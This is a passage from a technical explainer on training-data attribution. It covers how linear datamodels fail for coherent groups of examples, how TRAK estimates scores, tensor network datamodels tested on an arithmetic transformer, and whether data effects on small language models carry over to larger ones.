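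That is weaker than it sounds, because the mean square includes B₀. If an image's margin averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean square is 26, and the error can't exceed 4% of that even if none of the variation is linear. This may partly explain why the fits looked best for images the networks got confidently right or wrong, and worst for those near the decision boundary. To measure how much of the data's effect is linear, we would need to leave out B₀.

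### A hundred copies

A linear function can explain nearly all the variance over random subsets and still fail badly for a coherent group. Take the earlier example of identical copies that pull θ towards 1, but with 100 copies instead of ten. The response is again W/(W + 1), so removing all of them lowers θ from 0.990 to 0. If we include each copy independently and fit the best linear function without a penalty, we get:

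| Fraction included | Variance explained | Predicted fall when all 100 are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 0.990 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.248 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.040 |
| 75% | 99% | 0.018 |

The true fall is 0.990 in every row, so the prediction becomes less accurate as the fit improves. A random half nearly always contains between 35 and 65 copies, and over that range the response is almost a straight line with a very gentle slope. The match at 10% is a coincidence, because that fit puts θ at 1.79 with all the copies and at 0.80 with none, and only the difference between those values is right.

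Saunshi and colleagues give a general bound, under which the gap between a group's average effect and the additive prediction is at most (1 − p)^(−k/2) times the root mean square error of the linear fit, where k is the size of the group. For random halves and a group of 20, this factor is 1,024. A random half leaves out all 20 about once in a million draws, so even a very large error in that case hardly affects the average error.

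The error did not grow as rapidly in the removals that Ilyas and colleagues tested, perhaps partly because the behaviour they measured was the margin. Saunshi and colleagues consider a test image whose probability of a correct answer rises steeply once enough related images are in the training set, then levels off near 1. Removing one related image barely changes the probability, but removing many can bring it close to 0. The log-odds don't level off, and in this example they are exactly linear in the number of related images. The margin is similar to the log-odds.

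The copies have the same property. If we measure θ/(1 − θ) instead of θ, the response is W, and each copy contributes 1 whatever else is present. Fixed scores then predict every removal correctly, once we convert the result back to θ. But we know the right conversion only because this model has a formula. For a deep network, using the margin is an informed guess that worked well in the cases tested.

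### TRAK

TRAK is a way to estimate linear datamodel scores from a few trained networks instead of hundreds of thousands. For a classifier, it predicts the log-odds that the network gives to the correct class:

1. Linearise the network. Near the trained parameters θ̂, its output changes approximately in proportion to the change in parameters. Each example's output gradient then acts as a fixed list of features, and the network becomes a logistic regression on those features.
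2. Project the gradients. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a one-step formula. If uᵢ is the projected gradient of training example i, u that of the test example, and qᵢ the probability the network gives to example i's correct class, the score is

 uᵀ (Σⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ)⁻¹ uᵢ (1 − qᵢ).

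4. Average over several networks trained on different random subsets.

The formula in the third step comes from the Newton step for removing one example from a logistic regression, but omits the leverage correction that distinguishes the rescaled influence function.

The first and third steps are local. Linearising assumes that a retrained network stays close to θ̂ and that its gradients hardly change, so it can't represent a network that learns different features after a large group of training examples is removed. The one-step formula gives a slope with respect to the data weights, and the resulting scores are additive. Projection introduces some error but doesn't depend on the size of the change to the data.

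Averaging makes the result depend less on one training run. Because the networks are trained on only subsets of the data, it also changes where we measure the slope. For the 100 copies, the ordinary influence of one copy when 50 are present is 0.00038, close to the datamodel score of 0.00040 from random halves. A perfect version of TRAK would reproduce the datamodel here, so it would also fail to capture the effect of removing all the copies.

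### Tensor network datamodels

A datamodel doesn't have to be linear. For d groups of training data, Heidari and colleagues start from the form

v(z) = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …,

which continues up to the product of all d variables. It has up to 2ᵈ terms, and every function of the subset has exactly one such expansion. A datamodel that keeps the product terms can therefore tell apart the two-source cases that had equal Shapley values in the previous section.

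With 24 groups there are 16.8 million coefficients, too many to fit one by one. The usual remedy is to keep only pairs or triples, but this excludes behaviour that depends on more groups at once. Heidari and colleagues instead restrict the function to a sum of R products,

v(z) = Σᵣ ∏ⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ),

which takes only 2dR parameters. Suppose a model learns a skill if any one of ten sources is present. Then v = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z₁₀), which has 1,023 terms when multiplied out but is a sum of just two products. A second version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per group, and each matrix depends on whether its group is present.

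They tested both on a task in which a small transformer had to combine three steps of arithmetic, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some of the 24 data groups taught the same step and could replace one another, while groups that taught different steps were needed together. The researchers trained a new transformer for each subset and fitted each datamodel to 1,024 subsets. They then predicted the outcomes for new subsets, and the effect of removing every group that taught one required step:

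| Datamodel | Error on new subsets | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| All pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| All terms up to triples | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Selected terms up to triples | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel regression | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The joint removal is the closest test here to the hospital question, because it leaves no substitutes for the missing data. On this test, the tensor train had roughly half the error of the linear datamodel. The model with selected terms up to triples predicted new subsets much better than the linear datamodel, but its error on the joint removal was more than twice as large. Accuracy on random subsets can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a joint removal, as the example of the copies also suggests.

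This task was designed to contain strong interactions, and the gains on other tasks were smaller. For Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, the sum of products explained 0.67 of the variance in new subsets, compared with 0.58 for the linear datamodel. For the older language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify news articles, the tensor train fitted to 128 subsets estimated Shapley values only slightly better than the linear datamodel did. Simpler nonlinear datamodels generally did better on that task across different numbers of subsets.

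The method suits data that already comes in a modest number of groups, such as one per hospital, and someone must define those groups first. It is worthwhile when a developer wants to compare many combinations of groups rather than test a single removal.

### From small models to large ones

Even a thousand training runs are impractical for a large language model. Developers often experiment on small models instead and assume that the data affects a large model in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets, six of which each came from a single source such as Wikipedia, and measured each model's loss on six test sets.

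Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model, generally ranked the datasets much as the largest did. This held even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance, because their losses still varied with the training data. On two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, agreement was weaker for the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest. Agreement also varied between individual test examples, and was much stronger on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, than on SQuAD.

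These datasets differ by whole sources rather than by random subsets, which makes the experiment more relevant to coherent groups of training data. But it compared models trained on different sources and did not test removing one source from a mixture. The effects could also differ in size between the two models despite a high correlation over ten datasets, and 760 million parameters is small by current standards.

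Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the behaviour of large ones. On ImageNet, using a network 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the scores became much worse only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller. However, even the higher LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation between retrained networks unexplained, and the researchers caution that better attribution methods might not transfer across scale as well.
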